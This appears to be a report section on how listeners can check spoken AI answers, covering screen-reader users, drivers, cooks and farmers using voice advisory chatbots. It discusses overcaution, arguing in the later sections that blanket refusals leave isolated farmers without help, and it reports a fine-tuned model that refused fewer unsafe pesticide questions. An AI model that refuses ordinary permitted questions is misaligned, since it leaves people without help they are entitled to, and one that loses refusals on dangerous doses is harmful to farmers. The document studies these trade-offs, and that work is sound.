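These methods mostly test descriptions of things within reach. Touch can't confirm a train time or a medicine dose, but if the answer is written, blind people can go through it with a screen reader, which speaks the text on a screen. They can repeat a line, jump to a heading, follow a link or hear a word spelled out. Experienced users often set the screen reader to speak much faster than people talk. At 270 words a minute, which ordinary listeners can still follow, a 150-word answer takes 33 seconds instead of 60. Someone who reads braille can also send the text to a braille display and read it silently.

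A blind person using a typed chatbot with a screen reader can do most of what a sighted reader can, but may lose those abilities in the same product's voice mode. A live transcript restores them only if it works with the screen reader and the two voices don't speak at the same time. Designers who assume that blind people want a conversation may give them a worse way to check answers than they already had. However, people who have recently lost their sight may not have learned to use a screen reader this way, and a screen reader will read out a wrong description as clearly as a right one.

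### Answers heard while driving or cooking

Drivers cannot safely check a spoken answer by reading while they are on the road. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used Google's Gemini Live while driving on real roads. Talking to it took about as much mental effort as a hands-free phone call, which was more than following directions on a screen but less than a hard memory task. Drivers' glances away from the road averaged well under two seconds, the limit that the US road safety agency recommends.

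The method for measuring mental effort separated very easy tasks from very hard ones better than it separated tasks in between, so the assistant and the phone call may differ more in mental effort than the results suggest. The results also concern attention to driving, not to the answer. A driver who reaches a junction halfway through a reply may drive through it safely but miss a caveat in the answer.

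Few of Anderl and colleagues' participants looked anything up, even though they had nothing else to do. Drivers probably do so even less often, because they would have to remember both the answer and that it was doubtful, then look it up after parking.

How soon the listener will act matters more than whether their hands are free. A driver who asks when a museum opens tomorrow can check tonight, so the assistant could save the answer and its source and show them once the car has stopped. A cook who asks whether chicken is done at a certain temperature will serve it within minutes. Any warning has to come before then, so the assistant should give only the safe temperature and its source. If the answer contains several numbers, the assistant could give one at a time and wait for the cook to ask for the next.

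### When an uncertain answer is better than none

One reason for extra caution with these listeners is that they catch fewer mistakes. But many of them would otherwise get no answer, and an assistant that refused more often would not get them advice from an extension worker any sooner. In-person farming advice can cost 3,300 rupees per farmer a year, compared with 33 for Farmer.Chat, according to Rural Voice.

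A simple calculation shows how these arguments pull in opposite directions. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 units to the listener, acting on a wrong one costs 30, and a wrong answer that the listener catches costs nothing. Some listeners can ask somebody else instead, which is worth 6 units. The assistant should answer only if its chance of being right is above these levels:

| | Listener catches half the wrong answers | Listener catches none |
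|---|---|---|
| Has someone else to ask | 84% | 90% |
| Has nobody else to ask | 60% | 75% |

An assistant needs to be more confident before answering someone who can't check the answer, but having nobody else to ask lowers the required confidence by a larger amount. With these invented numbers, an assistant that is 80% sure should answer a farmer who can't check and has nobody else to ask, but should send a reader who can check and has others to ask to another source. Refusing more often would therefore hurt the isolated farmer on ordinary questions. But if a mistake is dangerous and a wrong answer does 1,000 units of harm, the assistant should be at least 99% sure before it answers that farmer.

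Digital Green's own tests show what a cautious system can leave out. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, broke experts' written answers into single facts and compared them with the facts in the models' answers:

| Model | Experts' facts that it included | Its own facts that matched the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 94.2% |
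| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, trained on experts' facts | 50.3% | 53.3% |

Llama rarely contradicted the experts because it said so little. The trained model included nearly four times as many of the experts' facts, but almost half of what it said did not match their answers. Some of that may still have been true. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues prefer the fuller answers because they think leaving out a safety precaution is riskier than adding a slightly imprecise recommendation. That is reasonable for advice about wearing gloves, but the score gives equal weight to leaving out that advice and giving a wrong dose.

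They therefore tested 200 pesticide questions separately. The original models contradicted the experts about six times, and the trained ones about three. At most two of these errors involved more than double the recommended dose. The numbers are too small to show how often farmers would hear a dangerous error.

The same training discouraged hedging. The developers wanted "precise values rather than hedged ranges", and they removed disclaimers such as "Please consult an expert" when they extracted facts. The training therefore gave a model no reward for referring a farmer to a human expert. A second model added safety precautions when it turned the facts into conversation, and the researchers say a responsible service should flag uncertain answers for experts. But that flag helps the farmer only if the spoken reply includes it. Training can also weaken refusals. In *KrishokChat* (2026), a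 model trained on Bengali farming questions became better at answering ordinary questions but refused fewer unsafe ones.

When a question is dangerous, an assistant has options between refusing and simply answering. In one of the researchers' examples, farmers should mix an insecticide at 0.5 millilitres per litre of water. A model that says "5 millilitres" is wrong by a factor of ten. A listener who misses the word "point" in a correct answer will make the same mistake, so "half a millilitre" is safer to say.

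The assistant could say, "Mix half a millilitre of the pesticide into each litre of water. That's half a millilitre. Show the bottle to your farm dealer before you spray." The instruction alone takes 4.8 seconds. Repeating the number adds 1.6 seconds, and naming someone to ask adds 4 seconds. Repetition protects against mishearing, but if the dose is wrong, it makes the error easier to remember. The assistant refers the listener to the dealer so that someone can catch a wrong dose.

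Giving the amount in a form the farmer can use would help. One lead farmer asked Digital Green not to "use a lot of mathematics" because some farmers had never been to school. The assistant has to ask how much the farmer's sprayer holds. If it holds 16 litres, the assistant can then say "eight millilitres for a full tank".

If the assistant isn't sure which pesticide is right, it can refuse to give a dose but still tell the farmer to pick off the affected leaves, keep children away from the field and take a leaf to the lead farmer. If it only says "I can't help with that", the farmer has to guess, and the guess may be worse than the answer the assistant withheld.

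Nobody yet knows how many farmers such rules would protect or how many they would leave without help. The AIEP groups are preparing studies of yields and incomes, and could also use them to count crops lost and people poisoned after bad advice. Satisfaction surveys are likely to miss these harms, because a farmer who never learns that the dose was wrong can't complain about it.
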